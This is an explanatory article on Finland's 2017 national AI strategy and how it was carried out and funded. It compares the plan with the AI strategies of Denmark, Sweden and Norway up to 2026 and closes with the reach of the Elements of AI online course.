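# Finland's 2017 AI strategy and the Nordic approach to national AI plans

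## How Finland drew up its 2017 plan and what became of it

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets a country's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and lists measures, the bodies responsible for them and sometimes funding. Finland published one of the first in Europe in October 2017, and Denmark, Sweden and Norway followed. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment published the Finnish plan in English as *Finland’s Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). It dealt mainly with applied AI, which is the use of AI in firms and public bodies rather than research into new AI methods.

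National AI plans tend to cover two kinds of software. Rule-based automation decides cases by rules that people wrote in advance, such as granting an allowance to everyone whose income falls below a set limit. Machine learning derives its behaviour from data, for example by learning from past cases which features go with which outcomes. The Finnish plan's definition of AI required an ability to learn, which suggests machine learning, but ordinary usage was looser. One citizen who answered the government's online survey complained that people were passing off hard-coded software as AI.

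The plan also promised AI literacy to every Finn, including the elderly. This meant a basic understanding of what AI is, what it can and cannot do, and how it affects daily life and work.

### Who wrote it

On 18 May 2017 Mika Lintilä, the minister of economic affairs, appointed a steering group to propose an AI programme. The appointment decision already included the aim of making Finland the best country in the world at applying AI. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia who chaired the board of the packaging company Huhtamäki, led the group. Six of its ten members came from business or investment, two from research and two from the civil service.

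Three sub-groups with a total of 64 experts did much of the work. Mika Vehviläinen of Cargotec, a maker of cargo-handling machines, chaired the sub-group on expertise and innovation. Kimmo Alkio of the IT company Tieto chaired the one on data and the platform economy, and Osmo Soininvaara chaired the one on changes in society and work. An existing group on digital government, led by Olli-Pekka Heinonen, supplied the part on the public sector.

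The steering group met five times and published its report in Finnish on 23 October, only five months after its appointment. The English edition followed on 18 December. The public had little part in the work. An open workshop drew 72 experts, and the online survey drew 46 answers. The group called the result an interim report and expected to revise it, which is one reason so much of it reads as a list of things to start.

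### Why a small country chose to apply AI

According to figures the steering group collected, the United States received about 66% of the world's AI investment in 2016 and China 17%. Technology giants, including Google and Baidu, invested an estimated $20–30 billion that year. The group argued that most new AI would therefore come from outside Finland whatever the government did, and that what mattered was the ability to use it.

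Finnish industry also suited this. The country had few companies built on digital platforms, but it had world-leading makers of forestry, mining and cargo machines. These makers also sold maintenance and other services, which had given them large stores of data. The group estimated that 350 firms in Finland applied AI. Three quarters of them already built on platforms from outside suppliers such as Microsoft, IBM and Google.

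That last figure reflects the main objection to the strategy, which is that a country that only applies AI depends on those who make it. One survey respondent said the greatest risk was that large foreign corporations would get hold of vital national data, such as health data, and sell back slapdash solutions. The group answered this only in part, writing that application alone would not be enough and that Finland also needed world-class research, though in a few chosen areas.

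On the credit side it listed:

- easy cooperation between firms, researchers and the state
- a well-educated population that likes technology
- a small, uniform market that suits pilot projects
- good public data, above all on health

The weaknesses were thin international links, few global companies, low foreign investment, a habit of avoiding risk, and money spread across small, separate projects. Cuts to research funding had also led firms to invest less. The two lists are not fully consistent, since the strengths included a broad consensus on the need for large and fast changes, while the weaknesses included a lack of courage for large reforms.

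### The eight key actions

Each action came with measures and a list of "actors", mostly ministries, agencies and companies. The table gives the main ones. Tekes, the state's innovation funding agency, became part of Business Finland in January 2018.

| Key action | Main measure | Responsible bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make companies more competitive through AI | "Ecosystems" in which firms and researchers share data and skills; innovation vouchers for small trials | Tekes, Academy of Finland, companies |
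| 2. Use data in all sectors | A new legal framework for data; MyData, which gives people control over data about themselves | Ministries that hold data, Ministry of Transport and Communications, the innovation fund Sitra |
| 3. Speed up and simplify adoption | An AI accelerator; test areas with quick permits | Companies, research bodies, Tekes, the state IT centre CSC, the research centre VTT |
| 4. Secure top expertise | A centre of excellence; a Master of Artificial Intelligence degree; online courses | Ministry of Education and Culture, Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, universities |
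| 5. Make bold decisions and investments | A permanent €100 million rise in innovation funding | The same two ministries, Tekes, Academy of Finland |
| 6. Build the world's best public services | The "Aurora assistant", a network of customer-service robots | Ministry of Finance, Finnish Immigration Service |
| 7. Set up new forms of cooperation | A team of AI experts directly under the Prime Minister | Prime Minister's Office, other ministries and agencies |
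| 8. Make Finland a trendsetter | Influence on the European Union's AI agenda | Ministries, the export network Team Finland |

The plan names responsible bodies, which many strategies do not, but its lists are long and it seldom puts anyone in the lead. For the legal framework on data, it lists only "various ministries and other authorities".

### What the government carried out

The steering group reported on its work in June 2019, in the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report, *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019). The report acknowledges that its lists of "actions taken" mix what the programme started with what others were doing anyway. The lists therefore show what happened in Finnish AI during those two years, but they are much weaker evidence of what the plan caused.

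Finland carried out several measures. The programme brought together 15 ecosystems with more than 100 organisations, in fields from shipping to health care. Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT opened the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence at the start of 2019. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor made the free online course Elements of AI, and the Ministry of Finance turned the Aurora assistant into a larger scheme called AuroraAI. Finland also got the European attention it wanted. Ala-Pietilä became head of the European Commission's expert group on AI, and in October 2018 Lintilä hosted a conference with political leaders from 22 countries.

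The AI accelerator was also set up, but later than planned and in a different form. The 2017 design called for 10 to 15 companies to contribute anonymised data and money, two or three universities to supply researchers, and a neutral body such as CSC to run a secure test environment, all by early 2018. The accelerator that opened in August 2018 was a service run by the trade association Technology Industries of Finland. It takes a small batch of companies with similar problems and works with them for six months, in three-week sprints, to move an AI application from trial into daily use. The first batch worked on speech technology for Finnish, with the telecoms company Elisa, the media company Alma Media and the retailer S Group as users and four smaller firms as suppliers. This was a sensible approach, since Finnish organisations were running many small experiments that never reached production.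 But the steering group conceded that the accelerator alone could not serve all Finnish businesses, a few of which were ahead while many were taking their first steps.

Other measures stalled or disappeared from view. The Master of Artificial Intelligence was still a concept that universities of applied sciences were promoting, and shared test environments, meant to speed up trials, were still a recommendation. Perhaps the plan's boldest administrative idea was a team of experts under the Prime Minister with its own powers and resources and the right to ignore legacy systems. The final report's chapter on that action does not mention the team. It instead describes the Ecosystem Forum, a discussion forum under the Prime Minister's state secretary that met about a dozen times in two years and could point out bottlenecks but not order ministries to remove them.

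### Data law

In the plan's most contentious sentence, the steering group called for the legal framework for data to be based on the importance of data to business, "not on data protection first". It wanted to extend this approach to the whole EU. The same chapter promised citizens the right to decide about data on themselves, but the group did not explain how to reconcile the two when a company's interest conflicted with a person's wishes.

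The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, instead strengthened the rights of individuals. By 2019 the group had changed its language and was presenting Finland as a possible pioneer of a "human-centred, ethical data economy" between the American and Chinese models. It still warned against interpreting the regulation too strictly.

MyData, meanwhile, ran into a legal gap. The regulation gives people a right to move their data from one holder to another, but only where the first holder processes the data by consent or under a contract. Public authorities mostly process data because a statute requires it, so the right does not cover the registers that MyData needed most, and a person's consent alone does not change that. Finland had solved this for education records by passing a special act, but the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment acknowledged that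 it was not possible to pass a separate act for every useful register. The group proposed a "sandbox", a restricted setting in which volunteers' data could move while officials worked out a general law.

### Whether the money came

The plan proposed a permanent €100 million increase in innovation funding from 2019, for applying AI and for company-led projects. It also included a permanent €100 million increase from 2020, tied to a reform of business subsidies, but the wording does not make clear whether this is a second €100 million or the same one. It also proposed returning innovation funding to 4% of GDP.

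Nothing in the final report's account of investments amounts to a permanent rise of that size. The sums that it does list are a mixed lot:

- Business Finland's AI Business programme had authority to grant €100 million over four years, and gave €34 million to 115 projects in 2018. It could also lend €60 million to new platform companies over two years.
- Vake, a new state development company, was prepared to put up to €100 million a year into AI, provided that it found suitable projects.
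- The Academy of Finland granted €17.8 million for AI research in 2018, and €8.3 million to the new AI centre for 2019–2022.
- The Prime Minister's Office backed 21 small pilots with €3,000–5,000 each.

The first item falls short of the request. The figure is the same, but €100 million spread over four years is €25 million a year, and then the funding ends. The Vake money would have matched the request in size, but in 2019 it was only an intention. The steering group called the AI centre's grant far from sufficient by international standards and wrote that Finnish investments remained fragmented, the same weakness it had found in 2017.

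### The growth scenarios

To show what was at stake, the group set out two futures for 2030. In the slow one Finland puts the brakes on AI and uses it only to make existing operations more efficient. GDP then grows by 0.8% a year and net employment falls by 0.5%. In the fast one companies and public bodies adopt AI actively and use it to create new business: GDP per person grows by 3% a year, and net employment ends up to 5% higher. Over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030 the growth rates compound like this:

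1.008¹³ ≈ 1.11  and  1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47

The choice seems to be between an economy 11% larger and one 47% larger. A gap that large would be a very strong argument for almost any AI policy.

The comparison is weak because the slow-growth figure is for GDP and the fast-growth figure is for GDP per person, and these grow at different rates whenever the population changes. If the population grew by 0.2% a year, for instance, 3% growth per person would mean about 3.2% growth for the whole economy, or 51% over the period. The mismatch does not necessarily exaggerate the gap, but it makes it unclear what is being compared, and it may simply be a mistake. Outsiders cannot check, because both figures come from an unpublished country appendix to a study by the consultancy McKinsey.

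A worse problem is that the scenarios differ both in how fast Finland adopts AI and in what it uses AI for, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment did not estimate how much of the gap between them any of the eight actions would close. Even a reader who accepts both growth rates cannot tell from them whether an accelerator or a €100 million rise is worth having.

Finland's economy has grown more slowly than even the slow scenario projected. It grew by a little over 1% a year in 2018 and 2019, shrank in 2020, recovered in 2021 and was then nearly flat. In 2024 it was roughly 3% larger than in 2017, compared with nearly 6% in the slow scenario. The pandemic, the break with Russia and high interest rates contributed heavily to the shortfall, so it does not show whether the AI plan worked. But it suggests that AI policy was never going to be the main difference between the scenarios.

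### The questions left for later

The 2017 report put off some of the hardest subjects, including the labour market, ethics and security, as "follow-up questions". On ethics, it did little more than promise to start a public discussion.

Soininvaara's sub-group took up work and ethics in June 2018. *Tekoälyajan työ* ("Work in the age of AI"; Koski and Husso, 2018) presents its findings, including McKinsey's other numbers for Finland: AI would destroy about 15% of jobs by 2030, and the country should be ready to retrain a million people. This is compatible with the 5% rise in net employment, since new jobs may outnumber lost ones, but it is much less comforting than the 2017 report. Soininvaara noted that Finland had lost jobs faster in earlier decades, but that people then mostly moved to better-paid work, while many might now have to accept lower pay.

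The sub-group's main proposal was a learning account for every Finn, paid for by the state, employers and employees. A year later, the steering group was still only recommending that someone explore the idea. But the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence*, a country report from February 2020, presents the proposal as policy, stating that Finland will create such an account or voucher.

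In October 2018, a new ethics sub-group under Meeri Haataja challenged companies to write their own principles for AI, and more than 66 organisations joined. The programme added work, ethics and security to its key actions, bringing the total to eleven. It did less to measure its own progress. The 2017 report had promised indicators that would let anyone follow that progress, but the final report recommends forming a monitoring group, and the programme still had no test for its aim of being "best in the world at applying AI".

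### From AI 4.0 to the plans of 2026

The steering group's term ended in 2019 with Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government. The economic affairs ministry's next programme, AI 4.0, ran from 2020 to 2022 and had the narrower purpose of getting AI and other digital technology into industry, especially small and medium-sized firms. In 2022 the government adopted the Digital Compass, a strategy for digitalisation as a whole in which AI is one subject among many. Unlike the 2017 plan, which named a sum, the Digital Compass has no budget of its own, so ministries have to weigh its aims against everything else they pay for.

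The old diagnosis was still current in 2026. In June a government panel published its advice on digitalisation, and the full title of the announcement, Valtioneuvosto's *Digipaneelin loppuraportti* (2026), calls for Finland to turn its strong starting position into economic growth. Computer Weekly's *Finland drives AI growth amid low take-up concerns* (2026) reports that a survey ten days later raised concern about how few were taking up AI in Finland, which had set out in 2017 to lead in its use.

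A newer industrial plan concentrates national resources on a few fields, led by what its backers call the world's first national AI model, according to Computer Weekly's *Finland bets industrial recovery on health AI, maths and quantum* (2026). The 2017 group had asked for this concentration, but a national model is harder to reconcile with its view that others would develop most AI and Finland would use it. The government also wants an AI-based public sector by 2031, with productivity up 20%, according to *芬蘭公部門2031年前全面導入AI 70萬員工受衝擊* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency.

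Security, one of the subjects left over from 2017, now has its own expert group. On 4 September 2026, Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen presented the group, which covers what AI means for foreign policy, national security and Europe's place in global competition (Helsinki Times, *Finland sets up expert group to assess AI security risks*, 2026). Its chair, Patrik Gayer, is a vice president at the company NestAI, and its recommendations were due by the end of November. It remains unclear whether this work or the industrial plan will lead to a new national AI strategy like that of 2017, with a single document covering business, research, skills and public services.

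## What Denmark, Sweden and Norway chose to do

Sweden followed Finland with a national AI strategy in May 2018, Denmark in March 2019 and Norway in January 2020. All four countries are small, rich and heavily digitised, and their plans cover mostly the same topics. But the governments differed on most of the decisions that any such plan requires: what to aim for, which ministry should lead, how much to spend, whether to set targets they could visibly miss, and what to do about ethics.

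| | Finland 2017 | Sweden 2018 | Denmark 2019 | Norway 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Best in the world at applying AI | A leader in using the opportunities of AI | Front-runner in responsible development and use | Leading the way in AI that respects individual rights |
| Lead ministry | Economic Affairs and Employment | Enterprise and Innovation | Finance, jointly with Industry, Business and Financial Affairs | Local Government and Modernisation |
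| Money | Request for a permanent €100 million rise | None of its own | DKK 60 million for 2019–27 | No total |
| Measurable targets | Indicators promised but not set | None | A few small ones, such as five public datasets to open in 2020–21 | None for AI use |
| Ethics | Mostly left for later | "Sustainable AI" as a running theme | First of four focus areas, with six principles | Principles from EU guidelines |

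### Sweden: a direction without a budget

The Swedish Ministry of Enterprise and Innovation's *National approach to artificial intelligence* (2018) is only about a dozen pages long. It lists fifteen needs under education, research, innovation and infrastructure, including test environments, common standards and more AI in non-technical degrees. The government deliberately gave none of them a budget or a date, because it meant the document to set a direction and leave priorities for later.

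Sweden's AI funding came from outside its national plan. In November 2017 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a private research funder, announced SEK 1 billion for AI research. Vinnova, the state innovation agency, put SEK 675 million (about €67.5 million) into AI projects in 2020 alone, according to *Annex 2*, a summary of the Nordic plans by NordForsk, the region's joint research-funding body. Vinnova's spending that year was about eight times what Denmark's plan set aside for nine years, so a plan's budget is a poor guide to what a country spends on AI.

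Five years on, Burden, Stenberg and colleagues (2023) evaluated the approach in *A Comparison of AI Policies and Programmes*, using official reports and interviews. They concluded that Sweden had made progress in using AI, although international rankings did not always reflect it. They noted the common criticism that the document was vague and unfunded, but also that Swedish governments had handled cancer and life science in the same way. Their bluntest advice was to set priorities, because Sweden could not be best at AI in health care, energy, forestry, cars, ships and policing. They also said it needed a way to measure progress that suited Swedish conditions.

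The interviewees came from Vinnova, the national AI centre AI Sweden, a Wallenberg research programme, the research institute RISE, and the group of officials who had driven the policy. Burden and Stenberg also work at RISE. Much of the evidence came from people with a stake in the policy, so the criticism is more convincing than the praise.

### Denmark: what €1.40 a head buys

Denmark's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Ministry of Finance and the Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs, has 24 initiatives and gives priority to health care, energy and utilities, agriculture, and transport. The government acknowledged that companies in the United States and China had accounted for more than 90% of global AI investment and patents over the previous decade, and that Denmark trailed Israel, Finland and Sweden even after allowing for population. But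 it set aside only DKK 60 million for 2019–27.

The strategy converts this to €9.2 million, a figure that later summaries repeat. Denmark had about 5.8 million inhabitants, so:

€9.2 million ÷ 5.8 million ≈ €1.60 per person

But the strategy's conversion to euros is wrong. The krone is pegged at about 7.46 to the euro, so DKK 60 million is about €8 million, the figure in the Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Fact sheet on the Danish National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy's rate is about 6.5 kroner, close to the US dollar rate at the time, so somebody may have used the wrong currency. At the right rate, the plan comes to about €1.40 per person, or 15 cents a year. The average initiative gets DKK 2.5 million over nine years, roughly enough to employ one official half-time.

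By February 2020 the government had lowered the budget to €5 million, according to the European Commission, or about €0.90 per person. This was a cut of about 38% from the correct earlier figure of €8 million. Using the incorrect figure of €9.2 million would put the cut at 46%.

Most of the money was in Denmark's 2019 budget, which gave DKK 295 million (€39.5 million) to research on digital technologies, including a new national research centre. That is about €6.80 per person and nearly five times the strategy's original budget. The centre covers AI as well as big data, connected devices and IT security, so not all of the money was for AI. The government also wanted DKK 200 million for a fund to test digital welfare technology with municipalities and regions, and proposed a DKK 20 million pool, which private investors would match, for investing in AI companies.

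### Norway: data and the law

Norway assigned its AI plan to the ministry in charge of local government and public administration, and much of the plan concerns how agencies work. NordForsk lists a national resource centre to help agencies share data, a review of laws that hinder AI in the public sector, guidelines for uncertain officials, and sandboxes for new uses of AI. The plan also promotes using public procurement to bring AI into government. It mentions funding for various projects but gives no total to compare with Denmark's.

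Norway is outside the EU but takes part in many EU programmes, and its government relied on them for research and digital investment. The government also took its ethical principles from the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, written by the EU expert group that Ala-Pietilä led.

### Ethics as a selling point

Denmark's six principles are self-determination, dignity, responsibility, explainability, equality and justice, and development. Under the responsibility principle, it must be possible to hold a person answerable for a decision that AI supports, and the government wanted doctors to keep making the final diagnosis. Development differs from the other five principles because its aim is AI that brings progress and growth. Denmark also relied on the draft EU guidelines and advice from its own expert group.

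Besides publishing principles, the Danish government set up a Data Ethics Council in May 2019 and a toolbox for companies that December. It also planned a law requiring the largest firms to explain their data-ethics policies, much as they already did for social responsibility. Sweden's 2018 document called for AI that was "ethical, safe, secure, reliable and transparent" but did not define these words. In 2023, Burden and colleagues still recommended that the country work out what sustainable and ethical AI meant.

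Danish ministers also hoped that responsible AI would give Danish companies a competitive advantage. Dexe and Franke (2020), in *Nordic lights?*, examined this idea in eight official documents from the four countries. They compared the texts with five ethical principles from the AI4People framework: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice, and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it). They then looked for any stated link between ethics and competitive advantage, and for measures that would produce that advantage.

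The study found some principles, links and measures in the governments' strategies, but the governments had not made them explicit. They often presented the principles as matters of growth, efficiency or cybersecurity. One link was a first-mover advantage, and one measure was to influence international standards.

Being early with responsible AI gives Nordic firms an advantage only if customers prefer it, or if other countries later demand what those firms already do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly met the second condition, but it also applies to American companies selling in Europe, so any head start lasts only until they comply. Sweden's government has since come to treat such rules largely as a burden. In *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026), it takes credit for pushing the EU towards simpler rules and wants new AI legislation to wait until the right standards exist.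 This suggests that it does not expect strict rules to favour Swedish companies.

### The plans in force in 2026

In 2024 Denmark's government added a Strategic Approach to AI with DKK 133.1 million for 2024–27, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. This is about DKK 33 million a year, five times the original rate of the 2019 plan. It funds a task force to spread AI through the public sector, a centre for research and advice, a platform for Danish language models, and free access to Danish texts for training them. The last three take up about DKK 112 million, including extra grants that the OECD counts as part of the total. That leaves only about DKK 21 million for the task force, although Denmark says it aims to lead the world in public-sector AI.

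The wider Strategy for Digitalisation, which all parties in parliament support, has more money. Its budget is DKK 740 million for 2024–27, but only two of its 29 initiatives centre on AI, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *Danish strategies for artificial intelligence*. A joint strategy with municipalities and regions covers 2026–29. Private money still matters greatly. The Novo Nordisk Foundation put about DKK 600 million into the centre that runs the AI supercomputer Gefion, and the state's investment fund added DKK 100 million.

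Sweden's government appointed an AI Commission in December 2023, and the commission's roadmap contained 75 proposals. In November 2025 Rashid Farivar, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, asked which of them the government had started, which it was preparing and which it had given low priority. Erik Slottner, the minister for public administration, listed measures in line with the roadmap and said that many other questions were in preparation, but gave no count.

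Slottner's answer, published as Finansdepartementet's *Uppföljning av regeringens arbete med AI-kommissionens färdplan för Sverige* (2025), specifies SEK 479 million for AI and data in 2026 and about SEK 500 million a year for 2027–30. These figures are far more definite than anything in the 2018 document. Two agencies get SEK 100 million each in 2026 to start a shared "AI workshop" for the public sector, according to Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden*. That project takes about two fifths of the 2026 sum.

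Comparisons of national AI budgets depend heavily on what each ministry includes. Sweden is spending about €4 per inhabitant in 2026, but this figure also covers data sharing and contributions to EU programmes. The Danish Strategic Approach comes to about €0.75 per inhabitant a year. Denmark's digitalisation strategy, which is broader than the Swedish figure, comes to about €4 a year.

In February 2026, Sweden replaced its 2018 approach with a new strategy that answers much of the old criticism. The accompanying *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, from the Government Offices of Sweden, consists largely of measures the government had already adopted in 2025. More than 100 agencies, county boards and universities have assignments or reporting duties on data and AI. Two agencies will follow up on the strategy every year, and the AI workshop should be fully operational by 2030.

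Sweden's main target, to be among the world's top ten AI countries, is weaker because the strategy does not name the ranking it means. Rankings weigh research, investment and use differently, so a future government could probably find one that suits it. Mikael Ljungblom of AI Sweden (2026) welcomed the clear goals but said they would take bold leadership and substantial investment.

Spending on computing power could rise quickly. The Swedish government would like one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, if it can settle the financing and energy supply. In October 2026 it authorised the tax agency to join the EU's procurement agreement for them, according to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa steg i satsningen på europeiska AI-gigafabriker* (2026).

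Norway's digitalisation strategy for 2024–30 largely took over from its 2020 plan. The government aimed for 80% of public agencies to use AI by 2025 and all of them by 2030. It had already promised at least NOK 1 billion for AI research over five years. The agency target is clear, unlike Sweden's, but agencies can meet it with little change, because an office where a few people draft letters with a chatbot may count as much as one that has rebuilt its casework. Finland's newer aim of raising public-sector productivity by 20% is a harder test if the increase can be measured.

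### Did the plans lead to more use of AI?

The best-known figures in favour of Finland's plan come from *Are Nordic organisations ready for AI?*, a survey of 1,211 leaders in companies and public bodies by the Danish think tank Mandag Morgen from around the end of 2023. In Finland, 61% said their organisation used AI for at least one of ten functions, compared with 52% in Norway, 48% in Denmark and 45% in Sweden. Mandag Morgen suggested that Finland's strategies and the Elements of AI course might have influenced the result.

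The survey supports only a possible link between the strategy or the course and Finland's lead. It is a single snapshot, so it cannot show whether Finland was already ahead before 2017, and it did not compare organisations that the strategy or the course had reached with others that they had not. It also took place just after ChatGPT had made AI available to anyone with a browser, and the most common use by far was generating text, which no plan from 2017 had anticipated.

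The dates of the plans do not explain the differences in AI use either. Among Denmark, Sweden and Norway, earlier plans went with lower use, the opposite of what one would expect if early plans worked. Sweden had the earliest plan and the lowest use, and Norway had the latest plan and the highest use.

Even the size of Finland's lead is uncertain. Mandag Morgen calls the gap between Finland and Norway insignificant. With about 300 answers from each country, the standard error of the difference is

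√(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 300 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.04

or 4 percentage points. The gap of 9 points is about 2.2 times that, slightly over the usual threshold of 1.96. But with six possible pairs of countries, one gap of this size could easily turn up by chance.

Official statistics put Denmark first instead. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees. In 2021, 24% of these firms in Denmark used AI, compared with 16% in Finland and 10% in Sweden. By 2025 the shares were 42%, 38% and 35%, the three highest in the EU, where the average was 20%. Sweden, which had the vaguest plan, gained the most of the three (25 percentage points), and Denmark gained the least (18).

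These figures do not support the idea that an earlier or more detailed plan led to more AI use. They do not show that vague plans work better either, since Sweden had the most room to grow. They are also unreliable from year to year. The Danish share fell to 15% in 2023 before rising again, probably more because of the survey than because of any change in Danish firms. All three countries had large firms, good networks and skilled workers before they had AI strategies, and these are at least as good an explanation for their high ranking.

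Finland ranked second with 38% of firms using AI in 2025, but that still left 62% not using it, which is consistent with the worry about low take-up that Computer Weekly reported in June 2026.

### One Nordic approach or four?

The case for a single approach rests mainly on the content of the plans. Tucker (2023), in *The future vision(s) of AI health in the Nordics*, compared how the four governments pictured AI in health care. Tucker marked every reference to health in the English versions, separated current uses from future ones, and grouped the passages into nine themes, such as regulation and the role of the state. Tucker found that all four governments presented the growth of AI in health as inevitable, driven by private companies and justified by greater efficiency. They described themselves as reacting to this development, but also as essential to it because they controlled the laws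 and the health registers.

The countries differed mostly in emphasis. Finland used more cautious language than Denmark and favoured pairing a doctor with an AI system for diagnosis. Norway said the least about health, although it imagined autonomous surgical robots in the long term. Sweden relied most on companies, arguing that public health care lacked the resources and skills to lead the change.

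Tucker's study uses Finland's 2019 final report instead of the 2017 plan. For Sweden, it adds a long analysis by Vinnova, an innovation agency, because the government's own document was short. Most of the Swedish findings on health come from that analysis, so they may reflect Vinnova's views more than the government's.

Tucker acknowledges that a study of four Nordic countries cannot show that their common vision is specifically Nordic, because that requires a comparison with other countries. Better evidence of a regional style comes from a 2020 comparison of 25 countries by Van Berkel and colleagues, which Tucker cites. In that comparison, the Nordic plans stood out for presenting trust and similar cultural conditions as an advantage in adopting AI.

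Studies of this kind show what governments wanted to say in public and what they took for granted, but not what anyone did afterwards. The budget for Denmark's strategy, for example, fell by more than a third within a year while the text stayed the same.

In practice, the four governments took different approaches. Finland organised companies, Denmark built institutions for data ethics, Sweden left the work to agencies and foundations until 2026, and Norway concentrated on data and law, and later on a target for agencies. NordForsk's *National AI strategies 2017-2023* identifies growth, welfare, skills and research as common themes, but these would fit almost any European plan. Iceland published its own policy in 2021, with ethics as its foundation. Greenland, the Faroe Islands and Åland have no separate AI strategies.

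Formal cooperation has been limited. In May 2018 the Nordic and Baltic countries declared that they would work together on digital skills, common data standards and ethical guidelines. Later work listed in NordForsk's *References and literature* includes a handbook on exchanging data across borders and recommendations on technology and democracy, but it doesn't commit governments to much. Sweden now also wants the Nordic region to become a global leader in AI, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden’s AI Strategy in five minutes* (2026), and plans to support new subsea cables from the region to North America and the Indo-Pacific.

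Denmark, Norway and Sweden are taking separate approaches to language, although closer cooperation would seem most natural there. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are similar enough for their speakers to understand much of what the others write, and all three governments worry that foreign companies will neglect small languages. Denmark is paying for its own platform and text collection, and Norway builds on the language bank at its National Library. Sweden is to appoint a national coordinator for Swedish language models, according to the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden's first comprehensive AI strategy aims for top-10 ranking* (2026).

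## Teaching the public about AI: the Elements of AI course

Elements of AI is a free online course, open to anyone, that teaches the basics of AI. The University of Helsinki and the company Reaktor launched it in May 2018, and by July 2026 more than 2 million people had signed up. Finnish ministers have presented it as an achievement of the country's AI policy. This is only partly fair, because the university and Reaktor conceived and designed the course, while the state paid to spread it across the EU.

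### How a university course became government policy

The 2017 plan mentions the course only briefly, in its discussion of companies' competitiveness. The University of Helsinki was preparing an AI MOOC in two parts, the first covering the basics and the second including coding. The steering group listed it among the easy ways for firms to try out AI. The promise of AI literacy for every Finn comes later, in the chapter on expertise, which recommends MOOCs in general, mainly for degree students and working people, but does not mention the Helsinki course.

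Ville Valtonen of Reaktor came up with the concept, and Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, became lead instructor, according to the credits on the Elements of AI website. The course's creators set a goal of training 1% of Finns, about 54,000 people, and challenged employers to enrol their staff. More than 200 organisations had promised to do so by September 2018, according to the university's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI*. A few months later the government was rolling the course out nationally, as MIT Technology Review's *A country's ambitious plan to teach anyone the basics of AI* reports. Several ministries and the Tax Administration also offered it to their staff.

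In *Elements of AI*, Heintz and Roos (2021) thank two Finnish ministries, a technology industry foundation, the Swedish-language cultural fund Svenska Kulturfonden and the European Commission for funding the course, but give no sums. The clearest case of state spending is Finland's gift to the EU. During its presidency of the EU Council in late 2019, Finland gave all member states the course in every official EU language instead of the usual pens and notebooks. This cost €1,679,000 from the budget of the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, according to The Nomad Today's *Finland to offer EU citizens free online training*. The Commission translated the course.

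Local partners and companies now pay much of the cost. Amazon and its cloud division pay for the Czech licence, for example. Reaktor's education business, now called MinnaLearn, sells employers a separate course that takes less than an hour. The Irish Elements of AI site advertises staff training as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### What the course teaches

The course has six chapters: what AI is, problem solving, real-world AI, machine learning, neural networks, and implications for society. It takes about 30 to 60 hours and requires no programming. It has no videos, because Heintz and Roos consider text easier to browse and reread. Anyone can read the material without registering.

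A computer checks the multiple-choice and numerical exercises, while other students, and sometimes instructors, grade the written answers. To pass, a student must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half of them right. According to the University of Helsinki's *Course Description* (2018), the course is worth two study credits, which people with a Finnish identity number can claim through the Open University.

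The mathematics is at school level, but it is real mathematics. Students work out the best move in a small game such as tic-tac-toe by assuming that the opponent will also play as well as possible. They also use Bayes' rule, which tells how far new evidence should change a probability. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The test then finds 9 of the 10 sick people, but it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy ones:

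9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

Only about one in twelve people who test positive is sick. The same reasoning applies to software that looks for fraud or crime, so it is useful for citizens to know.

A sequel, Building AI, followed in late 2020 and added the coding stage described in the 2017 plan. It explains the algorithms themselves at three levels of difficulty. The easiest needs no code, while the other two involve reading and writing Python, a common programming language, according to Good News from Finland. Students can earn up to two more credits. They don't need the €50 certificate to get the credits, according to the University of Helsinki's *Finland continues its quest to teach 1 % of the world*.

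In September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, the makers added material on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The Czech partner organisation, prg.ai, called this the largest update so far in *Popular AI basics course expanded with current topics and resources*. But the six topics Aschemann listed in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* in July 2026 are the same as in 2018, and none is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The foundations still apply, since chatbots and agents are also neural networks that learn from data, but they are less help to someone deciding whether to let an agent handle their e-mail.

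National versions can also become outdated. The Irish site sends visitors to the global version for the most recent material, and nobody is actively maintaining the Austrian one.

### How many people finished it

Most claims about the course's reach count people who signed up. In May 2023 the University of Helsinki announced in *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* that over one million people had "learned the basics". Ten months later, Roos (2024) reported on a slide in *from AI Literacy to AI Agency* that 158,543 people had finished the course, or 12.4% of those registered.

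| Date | Sign-ups worldwide | Completions worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Nearly 90,000 | 7,500 | University of Helsinki |
| December 2018 | Not given | Just over 10,500 | MIT Technology Review |
| May 2021 | More than 680,000 | More than 80,000 | Heintz and Roos |
| May 2023 | Over 1 million | Not given | University of Helsinki |
| March 2024 | 1,278,151 | 158,543 | Roos |
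| July 2026 | More than 2 million | Not given | Aschemann |

A 12% completion rate is good for a MOOC. Heintz and Roos cite an average of 3.1% for courses on edX, a large American platform, in 2017–18. People who stop halfway may have learned something useful too. But signing up takes a minute, so enrolment is poor evidence of AI literacy.

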